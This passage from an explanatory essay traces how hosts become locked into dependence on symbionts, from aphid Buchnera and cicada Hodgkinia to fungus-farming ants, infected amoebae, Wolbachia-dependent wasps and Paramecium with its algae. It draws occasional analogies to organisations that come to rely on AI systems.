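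The biologist Nancy Moran proposed in 1996 that this process explained a pattern in the genes of several inherited bacteria. In *Revisiting Moran 1996*, an interview by Sridhar (2019), Moran recalled having only a handful of gene sequences. They had changed faster than the same genes in free-living bacteria, especially at positions where a change alters the resulting protein. Moran's collaborator Paul Baumann was sceptical at first, because the aphid partnership seemed to work well. Some geneticists also objected that the paper did not clearly distinguish the ratchet from genetic drift, the broader process of random change in how common a gene variant is. Moran agreed that the distinction had been unclear, but said that far more data, including many whole genomes, had since supported the main conclusion.

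Selection probably contributes to the decay as well as chance. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria*, a study of bacteria in feather lice, found evidence that selection favoured the loss of genes whose functions duplicated one another. The decay may also slow over time. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts*, a study of bacteria in other lice, found that bacterial genes changed more slowly in older partnerships. This is probably because further mutations do more harm to badly damaged bacteria, so selection removes those mutations more effectively. Even so, Bennett and Moran note that genes are still disappearing in every group of obligate insect symbionts for which biologists have compared several genomes.

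The ratchet depends on isolation, so it applies less well to people. Someone who has forgotten one step of a technique can learn it from a book, or from a colleague who has forgotten a different step. The comparison therefore fits a skill still practised by only a few isolated specialists better than one that is merely becoming less common. This difference matters for a mathematical model of reliance on AI that describes AI users by analogy with *Buchnera*'s gene loss.

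### The rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran call the host's situation an evolutionary "rabbit hole". An insect that cannot reproduce without its bacteria has to keep them working as their genomes decay, so selection favours any change in the insect that makes up for their defects. But once the insect supplies a function, the bacteria no longer need their own gene for it and can lose it, and the insect then has to do more to keep them working.

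In mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their own outer layers. The insects now carry genes for this work in their DNA, and these genes are highly active in the cells that house the bacteria.

In some cicadas, a bacterium called *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, each of which has lost different genes, so the cicada needs all of them. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* describes how cicadas make up for this by passing more *Hodgkinia* cells to each egg. The paper includes the speculation that this could make further splitting more likely, because a larger inherited population contains more variation and the host has less control over which bacteria succeed.

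Bacteria may also evolve in ways that harm the host directly. A mutant that multiplies faster than the other bacteria can take over inside an aphid even if it makes fewer amino acids. Aphids with such bacteria will have fewer offspring. This selection among aphids limits how far the mutant can spread through the species, but it cannot stop such mutants from arising.

Depending on *Buchnera* limits where an aphid can live, because the bacterium dies at temperatures that the aphid would survive. *Buchnera* constantly makes as much of a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape as *E. coli* does under extreme heat, which suggests that many of its proteins have become unstable. Dependence can also restrict the aphid's diet. Some aphids cause plants to form galls, swellings in which the sap is probably richer than usual. In several of these species, *Buchnera* has lost the ability to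 make nutrients that the sap already supplied, so the aphids may no longer be able to live on poorer sap.

Moran told Sridhar that some hosts might be "dragged down" by their bacteria, but that this is hard to prove. The success of these insects is evidence against a general decline. Leafhoppers alone have more than 20,000 species, and most such partnerships are millions of years old. Bennett and Moran infer that new species in these groups must often have formed faster than old ones died out.

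*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two species that already cannot live apart. Each can evolve to take more from the other or to give more. In many of the simulations, the host ended up no better off than before the two began adapting to each other. Passing the symbiont only from parent to offspring could align the two species' interests, but below a certain host population size the symbiont still evolved to exploit the host. The model shows that two species can depend on each other completely without being in a mutualism, though this result is theoretical and was not measured in real insects.

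AI systems have been getting better, so they do not fit the role of *Buchnera* very well. An old computer system that a company cannot operate without is a closer match. Staff write extra programs to work around its faults, and each addition makes the system harder to replace.

### New partners, the same need

A host whose partner is failing may acquire another partner. The cedar aphid, *Cinara cedri*, carries the *Buchnera* with the smallest known genome, which has about 416,000 letters in its main chromosome. In *Serratia symbiotica from the Aphid Cinara cedri*, Lamelas, Gosalbes and colleagues (2011) examined the genome of *Serratia symbiotica*, a second bacterium that lives in the same insect. They used the genes that each bacterium had kept to work out what each could make.

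Neither bacterium can make the amino acid tryptophan alone. *Buchnera* makes a substance called anthranilate, which *Serratia* turns into tryptophan. *Serratia* has also taken over making riboflavin, a vitamin that *Buchnera* makes in pea aphids. *Serratia* relies on *Buchnera* for most other essential amino acids, so the aphid now needs both bacteria.

The genome of *Serratia* has started to decay as well. A free-living relative has more than 4,900 genes for proteins. The strain in pea aphids, which can live without it, has about 2,100, and the strain in cedar aphids has 672. Only 39 per cent of the cedar aphid strain's DNA still codes for proteins, compared with 87 per cent in the free-living relative. Much of the rest is probably the remains of genes that no longer work.

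When a second bacterium arrives, it can usually do many of the same things as the first. For a while the host has a backup, but neither bacterium needs to keep a gene that the other still has. Bennett and Moran point out that this overlap disappears over time, and that the host often ends up needing both. A company that uses two AI systems could lose its backup in a similar way if it gradually gave them different work.

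Replacement can happen more than once. In several *Cinara* species other bacteria have since replaced *Serratia*, as *Complex host/symbiont integration of a multi-partner symbiotic system in the eusocial aphid* notes. A few groups of aphids have lost *Buchnera*, and in one of them a yeast-like fungus has replaced it. A fungus has also replaced the decaying *Hodgkinia* in some cicadas. These insects no longer depend on a particular partner, but they still need something to supply the nutrients missing from sap. Fungus-farming ants have likewise changed crops without giving up farming.

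Successful replacements are rare compared with the rate at which new insect species form, and two recent experiments suggest why. In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, researchers infected grain beetles with the bacterium *Sodalis*. It drove out the beetles' long-standing symbiont but gave them no overall benefit, so it remained a pathogen. The beetles could survive because they do not need the original symbiont, at least in undemanding conditions. An aphid that lost *Buchnera* in this way would probably leave no descendants.

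The other experiment used a stinkbug that needs gut bacteria to grow to adulthood. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* tested strains of *E. coli* that could support the insect, including one that had evolved this ability in the laboratory. These strains outcompeted some of the natural bacteria, but insects that carried them laid fewer eggs. Bacteria new to a host can therefore outcompete its natural partners even if they benefit it less.

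The same species of stinkbug shows how a host can depend on bacteria without needing one particular kind. Lo and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers sterilised the surface of the eggs, where mothers leave the bacteria for their young. The young died before adulthood unless the researchers gave them soil, from which they picked up any of three suitable kinds of bacteria. Stinkbugs in other places carry two other kinds, which have smaller genomes and which the insects apparently cannot get from soil. Only these two kinds appear to be entering the kind of closed partnership that *Buchnera* has with aphids.

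Bennett and Moran mention one possible case of reversion. A subfamily of leafhoppers, the Typhlocybinae, may have lost its inherited symbionts after switching from sap to the contents of plant cells. If so, these insects stopped needing a partner to make the missing nutrients because their diet changed, not because they recovered the ability to make the nutrients themselves.

### A comparison of 106 partnerships

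The cases so far come mostly from sap-feeding insects. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) looks for a more general pattern in published experiments on 106 partnerships between bacteria and their hosts, which included insects, worms, plants and fungi. Each experiment compared hosts that had their bacteria with hosts that did not.

Fisher and colleagues measured dependence as the percentage drop in the host's fitness after it lost the bacteria. Experiments measured fitness by, for example, the number of offspring, survival, body size or speed of development. If an insect had 100 offspring with its bacteria and 48 without them, its dependence would be 52 per cent. That was the average for bacteria that pass mainly from parent to offspring, compared with 21 per cent for bacteria that hosts pick up from their surroundings or from unrelated hosts.

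Hosts also depended more on bacteria that provide nutrition than on those that protect against enemies. Losing nutritional bacteria reduced fitness by 43 per cent on average, compared with 28 per cent for protective bacteria. The drop was largest, at 61 per cent, for nutritional bacteria that pass from parent to offspring. The difference between nutritional and protective bacteria may be because hosts need food in every generation but need protection only some of the time.

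Closely related species tend to be similar, so Fisher and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, which made the difference between the two modes of transmission less certain. The range of plausible values for their main comparison included zero, so it failed one of their two tests for significance, although most of the range pointed towards greater dependence under vertical transmission. The result passed both tests when they used only experiments that counted offspring and adjusted for the hosts' ancestry. The evidence on function is weaker, because the main comparison included only seven protective partnerships and an experiment without a realistic number of enemies can make a protective bacterium look useless.

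Among the 54 partnerships for which Fisher and colleagues found an age estimate, age did not predict dependence. This suggests that people should not assume a dependence is shallow just because it is recent, though the estimates are too uncertain to show that time is irrelevant.

A correlation also cannot show that vertical transmission causes dependence. Dependence could instead lead to vertical transmission, since a host that already needs its bacteria benefits more from passing them directly to its young. There are also clear exceptions to the pattern. Some aphids inherit a protective bacterium called *Regiella*, but experimenters can remove it without noticeably harming the insect. Giant tubeworms on the deep-sea floor cannot live without their bacteria, yet each generation picks them up from the surrounding water.

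## Fungus-farming ants: a commitment with no known return

Fungus-farming ants grow their partner in gardens, usually underground, while aphids carry theirs inside their own cells. A colony could therefore, in principle, leave its garden and find other food. Ants have farmed for tens of millions of years, but biologists know of no farming species that has gone back to hunting and gathering.

The best-known farmers are the leaf-cutting ants of the American tropics. *The Evolutionary Innovation of Nutritional Symbioses in Leaf-Cutter Ants* (Aylward, Currie and Suen, 2012) describes how workers cut pieces of fresh leaf, carry them to the nest and add them to a spongy mass of fungus, which digests them. The fungus grows swollen tips rich in fats and carbohydrates, which are the larvae's only food. Adult workers can also drink plant sap and fruit juice.

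The ants pull out infected pieces of the garden, lick away the spores of other fungi, and collect them in a small pocket inside the mouth. They fertilize the garden with droppings that contain digestive enzymes from the fungus they have eaten. Many also carry bacteria whose antibiotics suppress a parasite of the crop.

Before her mating flight, a young queen packs a pellet of fungus from her mother's garden into a pocket in her mouth, and she later uses it to start a garden for her new colony. The crop therefore passes mainly from parent to offspring, as *Buchnera* does in aphids, although farming ants have sometimes acquired crops from elsewhere.

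### From rubbish heap to garden

*The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, 2024) uses dated family trees of 475 fungi and 276 ants to estimate that ants began farming about 66 million years ago and had fully domesticated one lineage of crops by about 27 million years ago. The first date coincides with the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous period, which interrupted photosynthesis for months. Living plants became scarce and fungi flourished on the dead ones, so ants that brought dead matter to a fungus would have had food when many other animals starved.

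The match with the asteroid is less exact than it looks, because the estimate for the ants could be wrong by 13 million years in either direction. In *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*, Nygaard, Hu and colleagues (2016) put the origin later, at 55 to 60 million years ago, with a plausible range of 44 to 72 million. The two estimates overlap. A stricter version of the 2024 analysis also suggests that the ants began growing their present crops well after farming ants first appeared.

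Farming may have grown out of an accidental association. Schultz and colleagues found that a fungus from the nest wall of *Wasmannia auropunctata*, an ant that does not farm, belongs to a group that farming ants grow. They suggest that the ancestors of the farmed fungi lived on ants' refuse and evolved to offer food to ants that moved them around. Similarly, the wild ancestors of tomatoes and squashes grew on rubbish dumps and cleared ground around human camps before people planted them.

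All 247 living species of farming ants need their fungal crops, but only some of the crops need the ants. Biologists judge a crop's dependence partly by whether anyone has found its mushrooms growing away from ant nests.

| Type of farming | Ant species | Crop also found growing wild? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (the oldest type) | 85 | Yes |
| Yeast | 19 | Yes |
| Coral fungus | 30 | No |
| Higher (includes leaf-cutters) | 113 | No |

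The ants are obligate farmers, while the lower and yeast crops are facultative partners that can live without them. If the dates are right, ants depended on their crops for almost 40 million years before any crop became equally dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a similar imbalance, in which people need AI systems that do not need people. Despite the imbalance, the ants seem to have kept control of their gardens, since they went on moving, weeding and manuring the crop. However, as Sapountzis, Zhukova and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reconstructing the functions of endosymbiotic Mollicutes in fungus-growing ants*, one could equally say that the fungi domesticated the ants to look after and spread them.

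### Two missing enzymes

Nygaard and colleagues compared the genomes of seven farming species to see what had changed since their ancestors began to farm. The most striking loss involved arginine, a nitrogen-rich amino acid. The ants had lost the enzymes for the last two steps in making it, argininosuccinate synthase and argininosuccinate lyase.

The lyase gene was probably lost first. Broken pieces of the synthase gene are still recognisable in several species, which suggests that it decayed later. Relaxed selection would produce this order. Once an ant lacks the lyase, which is the last enzyme in the pathway, the synthase makes a substance that the ant can no longer turn into arginine, so damage to the synthase gene does little further harm.

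Nygaard and colleagues concluded that farming "probably became irreversible" when the ants lost the ability to make arginine and came to rely on their crop for it. In support, they note that no farming ants are known to have returned to hunting and gathering. This is evidence because a species that had gone back would appear in the family tree as a non-farmer surrounded by farming relatives. But the 247 species all descend from the same first farmers, so they are not 247 independent tests. And a lineage that returned to hunting and then died out would have left no trace in the tree.

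The farming ants split early into two branches, and biologists had previously studied this loss only in species from one of them. To establish when the loss happened, *Phylogenomics and Divergence Dating of Fungus-Farming Ants* (Ješovnik, González and Schultz, 2016) examined a species from the other branch, *Apterostigma megacephala*. The researchers sequenced its transcriptome, the RNA copies that cells make of the genes they are using, and found none for either enzyme. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of both branches had already lost both enzymes.

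Ješovnik and colleagues discuss two weaknesses in this evidence. First, they sampled only adult workers, and ants use these genes more as larvae, so the search could have missed a working gene. This seems unlikely, since the same search found two other genes that process arginine. Second, *A. megacephala* grows the leaf-cutters' highly domesticated crop, which it acquired relatively recently, so it might have lost the enzymes separately. But an ant from the first branch also lacks them, and it grows an undomesticated crop. Ješovnik and colleagues still describe their result as inconclusive until someone examines larvae.

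Even if they are right, farming could have started before or after the loss of the enzymes. By their estimates, the ancestors of farming ants separated from other ants about 66.7 million years ago and split into two branches about 53.6 million years ago. Both the start of farming and the loss of the enzymes would fall somewhere in those 13 million years.

### Could an ant without these enzymes live by hunting?

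Arginine is common in animal tissue, so an ant that returned to eating prey would get it from its food. Whether the loss could have trapped the ants depends on how much arginine their ancestors made. Martins, Romão and colleagues (2025), in *The loss of the urea cycle and ornithine metabolism*, searched the genomes of 150 insect species for the genes involved in making it. In many animals, the last part of that process has three steps.

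1. One enzyme turns ornithine, a related amino acid, into citrulline.
2. Argininosuccinate synthase turns citrulline into argininosuccinate.
3. Argininosuccinate lyase splits this to release arginine.

No insect in the study had a working enzyme for the first step. Insects with the other two can therefore only recover arginine from citrulline, which their cells produce when they use arginine to make the signalling molecule nitric oxide. According to Ješovnik and colleagues, every non-farming ant that biologists had examined by 2016 had both enzymes, but on this evidence they too must get arginine or citrulline from their food. The farming ants lost a way of recycling arginine, and their ancestors probably never could make it from scratch.

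By contrast, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) write in *Genome of the parasitoid wasp Cotesia chilonis* that many insects keep the whole pathway but use it inefficiently. Martins and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a widely used database, which labels some insect genes as the first enzyme even though they lack the parts of the enzyme that carry out the reaction. Feeding experiments also favour their account, since citrulline can replace arginine in an insect's diet but ornithine cannot.

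Some other insects that lack both enzymes live by eating animals. Martins and colleagues found neither gene in any of the dragonflies and damselflies they examined, which are hunters. In total, 43 of the 150 species lacked both genes. Ye and colleagues, who compared 72 insects and other arthropods, also concluded that the genes had disappeared independently many times.

The wasp that Ye and colleagues studied is a useful comparison because it belongs to the same order of insects as ants. Its larvae grow inside caterpillars and feed on them. Ye and colleagues raised five-day-old larvae on artificial diets, each of which lacked one amino acid. Larvae without arginine stopped developing, while those without glycine, which they can make themselves, survived. In nature the larvae get the arginine they need from the caterpillar, so an entirely animal diet can meet an absolute need for it.

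Losing the enzymes therefore cannot by itself have prevented the ants from returning to hunting. It would have made it harder for them to return to food with little arginine, because they could no longer recycle the arginine they had. Even on that diet, a different partner might have helped. *Genome Evolution of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Ants* reports that bacteria living in some non-farming ants have all the genes for making arginine and the other essential amino acids.

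### Cause, consequence or coincidence

The loss was more likely a result of the ants' diet than the cause of their commitment to it. An animal can survive losing a recycling enzyme only if its food already contains enough arginine. The fungus the ants farm is a plausible source, and Aylward and colleagues cite the discovery of free arginine in the fungus of one leaf-cutting species. Sapountzis and colleagues found that two kinds of bacteria in farming ants carry genes for breaking arginine down. They propose that the fungus supplies more arginine than the ants need, and that the bacteria turn the surplus into ammonia, which the ants return to the garden as manure.

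*Isolation and characterization of mollicute symbionts from a fungus-growing ant* confirms that related bacteria from another farming ant break down arginine in the laboratory. But the same reaction can protect bacteria against acid, so its presence does not prove a surplus of arginine. Today's crops also cannot show how much arginine the first crops contained.

Prey could also have supplied enough. The closest living relatives of the farming ants, the dacetines, probably descend from specialised hunters of springtails, which are tiny soil animals. If dacetines lack the same two genes, the common ancestor may have lost them before farming began, so the loss could not be used to date the ants' commitment to farming. Neither of the 2016 studies included a dacetine. *Wasmannia auropunctata*, a slightly more distant relative, has both genes, but the farmers' ancestors could still have lost them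 after the two lineages separated and before farming began.

The most direct test would be to raise farming-ant larvae without fungus, on food that contains arginine, much as Yeh and DeRisi kept malaria parasites alive with one compound. To study gut bacteria, Sapountzis and colleagues kept adult leaf-cutters without a fungus garden for seven days, on a solution of sugar and citrate. But adults no longer grow and need little nitrogen, so their survival would be almost no evidence that larvae could live without fungus. If larvae did well on prey, something else would have to explain the lock-in.

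### What else may keep the ants farming

Several other changes may matter as much as arginine. Many gene families shrank around the time farming began, apparently because the ants no longer needed some genes. The leaf-cutter *Atta cephalotes* has fewer genes than other insects for one group of protein-digesting enzymes. It also has 54 genes from a large family that helps neutralise poisons, compared with 107 and 136 in two non-farming ants. A predictable diet may reduce the need for such genes, but an ant that returned to varied food might need them again.

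Another possible explanation for why farming ants never stopped farming, the rapid rearrangement of their genes, now looks much weaker. Nygaard and colleagues found that genes had moved around on the chromosomes of farming ants faster than in any other animal group they could compare, including other ants. In *Adaptive radiation and social evolution of the ants*, Vizueta, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined many more species, with 163 ant genomes in all, and found rapid rearrangement in three large groups of ants that do not farm, so it is not specific to farming.

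Factors other than genes may also keep the ants from returning to hunting. Their larvae live on fungus, and their workers' behaviour is organised around growing it. A colony that began to hunt would also have to compete for prey with ants that never gave up hunting. Nobody has measured how much these factors matter, but their effect would resemble lock-in by cost.

The early history of farming makes it more puzzling that no ants are known to have given it up. Nygaard and colleagues describe the first farmers as metabolically less efficient than ants with ordinary diets. Farming ants with undomesticated crops have lower metabolic rates than other ants, and rates returned to normal only in species with domesticated crops. If this was a handicap, it lasted roughly 30 million years, and selection should have favoured any lineage that could escape it.

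A low metabolic rate isn't necessarily a handicap, though. In *Metabolism And The Rise Of Fungus Cultivation By Ants*, Shik, Santos and colleagues (2014) suggest that the early farmers benefited from keeping more of the colony's living tissue as fungus and less as ants. The garden would then have served as an energy store. They say this idea still needs testing. If it is right, early farmers may have had no reason to stop farming, so the fact that they continued is little evidence of whether they could have stopped.

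The same uncertainty applies to why an organisation cannot give up an AI system. A firm whose fees and deadlines are now based on the system's speed could not give it up just by retraining its staff, although their lost skills are easy to notice and blame.

### How the crop became dependent

The crop's commitment is easier to trace. Nygaard and colleagues found that an undomesticated crop had more genes for breaking down plant carbohydrates than any of the other farmed or wild fungi they compared. The first farmers apparently grew versatile fungi that could digest whatever dead material the ants brought. Fully domesticated crops have fewer of these carbohydrate genes and have lost key genes for breaking down lignin, the tough material that stiffens wood. One lignin gene's loss is clear because the genes on either side of it are still in their old order.

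The ants' habits fit their crop's reduced ability to digest plants. Leaf-cutters and their relatives mostly collect soft leaves and petals, and *Atta* workers leave behind the tough central ribs of leaves that they otherwise harvest completely. Their colonies also build large waste heaps that contain much undigested plant material. Nygaard and colleagues think that this reduced ability probably prevents the crop from living alone on dead plants.

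Isolation may have come before most of these losses. The climate cooled sharply about 34 million years ago, and dry grassland and open woodland spread across South America. Schultz and colleagues suggest that some farming ants moved into these drier places and took fungi from the wet forest with them. The crops could no longer exchange genes with their wild relatives in the forest. If so, a crop would have needed the shelter of the nest as soon as it arrived, even with all its genes intact, and would have lost the ability to live elsewhere only later.

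### New crops and ants that live off other farmers

Leaf-cutter ants depend on farming, but they have changed crops. Nygaard and colleagues date the first leaf-cutters to about 15 million years ago, but the ants began growing the ancestor of their present crop, *Leucoagaricus gongylophorus*, less than 10 million years ago. It came from a lineage of fungi that other farming ants grew. The two main groups of leaf-cutters, *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, had already separated by then, so they must have adopted it after the split.

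This is partner replacement, as in insects that replace decayed bacteria, but the leaf-cutters may have switched because they found a better crop. *L. gongylophorus* carries extra sets of chromosomes from different sources, which is unusual in a fungus but common in crops that people have bred. Nygaard and colleagues suggest that this helped leaf-cutters to dominate their surroundings. Some *Atta* colonies have millions of workers, while colonies of the smallest farming species have a few dozen.

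One group of *Apterostigma* ants made a more radical change, switching from the usual family of fungi to distantly related coral fungi, which ants first cultivated about 21 million years ago. None of these changes reduced the ants' need for a crop of some kind.

A few leaf-cutter species no longer farm, but they still depend on the crop and now also on the ants that grow it. *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* examines three that live inside the colonies of other leaf-cutters, a way of life that evolved twice among them. Socially parasitic ants like these depend completely on their hosts, and most have lost their own workers. As the paper's title indicates, their genomes have decayed further under relaxed selection.

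### Ant farming and human farming

Farming also had drawbacks for humans at first. Nygaard and colleagues note that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than hunter-gatherers in the same regions. Humans could not all return to hunting and gathering either, because wild food could not support today's population. But this dependence does not come from losing a gene, and individuals can still learn to hunt and gather.

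Nygaard and colleagues end with the same contrast. Ants and their crops changed each other gradually through natural selection, and large-scale ant farming came to depend on a single crop lineage with little genetic variety. Human farming developed through culture, as people domesticated many crops within a few thousand years by choosing which plants to grow. Their own genes have changed only modestly, "at least so far".

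## Amoebae and wasps that came to need an infection

Aphids and farming ants rely on partners that feed them, but some hosts have come to need a microbe that began as a harmful infection and may never have given them anything in return. This kind of dependence can also develop much faster. It took less than two years in one laboratory amoeba, while the gene loss in aphids' bacteria took millions of years.

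### A sick laboratory strain

*Amoeba proteus* is a single-celled predator, large enough for a biologist to operate on under a microscope. In 1966, bacteria related to the cause of Legionnaires' disease invaded strain D, which the biologist Kwang Jeon was studying. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) report in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* that the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and starved more easily, and that some died. Jeon kept the amoebae and bacteria together for five years without selecting for any particular outcome. By then the infected strain, now called xD, grew normally, although its cells contained as many bacteria as before.

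The xD amoebae also could no longer live without the bacteria. At about 27°C the bacteria disappear, apparently because the amoebae digest them, and the amoebae then die within two weeks. Uninfected D amoebae grow well at that temperature, so heat alone does not explain the deaths.

Researchers could repeat the process by infecting healthy amoebae. In *Strain-specific proteins in symbiotic and non-symbiotic amoebae*, Kim (1983) used a chemical that made D amoebae swallow more than 30,000 bacteria each. Four days later only about 1,600 were left in each amoeba, but these doubled every two and a half days and reached 43,000 by day 16. Newly infected amoebae became dependent on the bacteria within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations. Dependence may develop much faster. In *Loss of a Strain-Specific Protein by Bacterial Infection in Amoeba proteus*, Ahn and Park (1985) found that amoebae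 already needed the bacteria after 50 days, which would be fewer than 20 generations at the same rate of division.

### Moving nuclei between cells

The infected amoebae might have recovered simply because the bacteria became milder. To find out whether the amoebae had changed too, Jeon exchanged nuclei between infected and uninfected cells. A nucleus from the infected xD strain could no longer survive in a cell without the bacteria.

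In *Nuclear Lethal Effect and Nucleocytoplasmic Incompatibility Induced by Endosymbionts in Amoeba proteus*, Lorch and Jeon (1982) put nuclei from uninfected amoebae into infected cells whose own nuclei they had removed. Within a few cell divisions, many of these nuclei had become incompatible with uninfected cells and could kill amoebae of the strain they came from. This change happened far too fast for damaging mutations to have built up under relaxed selection.

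Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, removed the bacteria from xD amoebae by warming them. At first they could revive the amoebae by injecting bacteria, but after a longer period without bacteria the damage was irreversible. Nuclei from the deprived amoebae still worked when transplanted into normal cells, but a fresh nucleus could not save a deprived cell, so the damage was in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

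### An explanation that failed

For some years researchers thought the amoebae needed the bacteria to supply SAM synthetase, an enzyme that cells use to make a compound involved in many essential reactions. Choi, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *Evidence for Simbiont-induced Alteration of a Host's Gene Expression*, found that xD amoebae had stopped using their own gene for this enzyme, yet still had about half the enzyme activity of uninfected amoebae. They inferred that the bacteria had switched off the amoeba's gene and were supplying the enzyme themselves.

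Kwang Jeon's doctoral student Taeck-Joong Jeon tested this idea and found that the enzyme came from the amoebae, not the bacteria. In *Regulation of S-adenosylmethionine synthetase genes in amoebae by bacterial endosymbionts* (2003), he showed that amoebae have a second gene for the enzyme, and that infection switches them from the first gene to the second. When he removed the bacteria, the second gene became less active and the first, which had been silent but not lost, came back on.

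Later measurements agreed with this. Amoebae that had lost their bacteria contained about as much of the compound as uninfected ones, and died even when it was added to their water. Malaria parasites without their plastid survived in the laboratory when given a single compound, but nobody in this work found one that did the same for the amoebae. Kim had found a protein that the bacteria apparently make and pass to their host, but did not show that the amoebae need it.

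It is also unclear whether the amoebae gained anything. Sørensen and colleagues call the result a mutualism, but they report that infected amoebae recovered their normal growth, not that they outgrew uninfected ones. The xD strain also remained more sensitive to starvation, overfeeding and heat. The amoebae died without the bacteria, which shows that they needed the bacteria but not that they benefited from them.

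### Wasps that cannot make eggs

A similar dependence has arisen in nature in *Asobara tabida*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae. Like many insects, it carries *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside cells and pass from mothers to their young. *Wolbachia* usually behaves as a parasite that manipulates its host's reproduction, and most hosts can live without it.

*Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* reports that every wasp tested from 13 populations was infected. When the researchers removed the bacteria with antibiotics, the females produced no mature eggs.

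The antibiotic itself might have caused this. Gerardo and Hurst warn that tetracycline, a common antibiotic, also affects mitochondria, so it may harm animals that never needed their bacteria. Two observations make this explanation unlikely for *Asobara*. The same treatment did not stop egg production in *Asobara citri*, a close relative that does not carry *Wolbachia*. Researchers also used a moderate dose to remove two of the three *Wolbachia* strains in *A. tabida*. *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* reports that the wasps that kept only the third strain founded a line that has bred for about 100 generations. Only that strain is necessary for making eggs. The other two reduce the number of offspring that infected males have with uninfected females, which helps an infection spread whether or not it benefits the wasp.

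The leading explanation involves apoptosis, the controlled self-destruction of a cell. Some cells in the ovary have to die for an egg to develop properly. Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, linked the wasp's dependence to interference with this process. The review *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes the proposed sequence of events.

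1. The wasp's cells respond to infection by destroying themselves.
2. *Wolbachia* suppresses this response.
3. Too few cells now die for eggs to develop normally, so selection favours wasps with a stronger signal for cell death.
4. The stronger signal and the bacteria's suppression balance each other, and the wasp makes eggs normally.
5. If an antibiotic removes the bacteria, nothing holds the signal back. Too many cells die and the eggs fail.

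Iron may also play a part. It is essential to cells but toxic in excess, and *Wolbachia* may take up some of the surplus. *Wolbachia Interferes with Ferritin Expression and Iron Metabolism in Insects* (2009) reports that infected wasps given extra iron had, in the most extreme cases, as much cell death in their ovaries as wasps without bacteria. Infection helped developing wasps survive the extra iron, so the bacteria may do some good under unusual conditions. This does not show that the bacteria helped the wasp's ancestors, which may have tolerated iron better.

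If the cell-death explanation is right, the wasp still has its machinery for making eggs, unlike the ants, which lost their enzymes. But this machinery is now adjusted to the bacteria's presence. Suppose a firm's AI system rejects too many job applicants, and managers compensate by lowering the requirements in their advertisements. If the firm then switched the system off, it would get many unsuitable candidates, even though its staff were as good at judging them as before. The firm could fix this by restoring the old requirements.

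Wasps cannot make the equivalent correction so easily. French females without *Wolbachia* produce no eggs, and Canadian ones produce a few that abort, so wasps that lose the bacteria leave no offspring in which a weaker signal could evolve. The signal would have to weaken while the wasps were still infected, and that might result in too little cell death.

### When only one partner becomes dependent

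The amoeba and the wasp are single cases, so biologists can learn little from them about how much dependence varies. Biologists can compare degrees of dependence more directly in *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism that keeps green algae called *Chlorella* inside its cell. The algae make sugar from sunlight, and the host gives them nitrogen in return.

The exchange mostly benefits the host. Sørensen and colleagues report that *Paramecium* grows better with algae than without them in bright light, but worse in the dark. The algae grow faster outside the host at every light level. The host also controls how many algae it carries, partly by digesting them.

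In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) separated five pairs of hosts and algae. They killed the algae in some hosts with chemicals and strong light, and broke other hosts open with ultrasound to release living algae. They then measured how well each partner grew alone.

| Pairing | Host without algae | Algae without host |
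|---|---|---|
| 186b | Grew slowly | Grew |
| HA1 | Grew slowly | Grew |
| CT39 | Declined | Grew |
| HK1 | Did not survive | Grew |
| Dd1 | Declined | Did not grow |

Three of the five hosts needed their algae, but only one of the five algae needed its host. Minter and colleagues suggest that algae keep the ability to live alone because they gain so little from staying. The host benefits more and has more control, yet it is more likely to become dependent. Cells likewise control their mitochondria but depend on them.

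Dependence did not make the partnerships more productive. The two pairings in which both partners could live alone, 186b and HA1, reached higher growth rates together than HK1, whose host could not survive without algae. They also came from the wild more recently, in 2006 and 2010, whereas HK1 and Dd1 had been in the laboratory since 1990 and 1995. Dependence may therefore have evolved in captivity, where steady light meant that hosts rarely had to manage without working algae. Minter and colleagues predict that dependence is less likely to evolve where light or food varies a lot. Five pairings are too few to confirm either idea.

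### Why full dependence should be rare

An organism that benefits from a partner but can also live alone seems to have the best of both worlds. Nguyen and van Baalen (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, used a mathematical model to ask when a symbiont would evolve to give up living alone. They assumed that effort spent on finding hosts leaves less for reproduction. If hosts do not pass the symbiont to their own young, the average number of offspring that a free-living symbiont leaves is

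R = (r + h × t × L) / (h + m)

Here r is its rate of reproduction outside a host, h is the rate at which it finds hosts, t is its rate of reproduction inside one, L is how long it stays there on average, and m is its death rate outside.

Suppose a facultative symbiont has 0.6 offspring a day outside a host and finds hosts at a rate of 0.5 a day. A mutant cannot reproduce outside but finds hosts twice as fast. Both die at a rate of 1 a day outside, and both stay in a host for two days. Living in a host adds b offspring a day to each one's outside rate. On average, the facultative symbiont then leaves (1.2 + b) / 1.5 offspring, and the mutant leaves b. The mutant does better only if b is more than 2.4, which is four times the 0.6 offspring a day it gave up.

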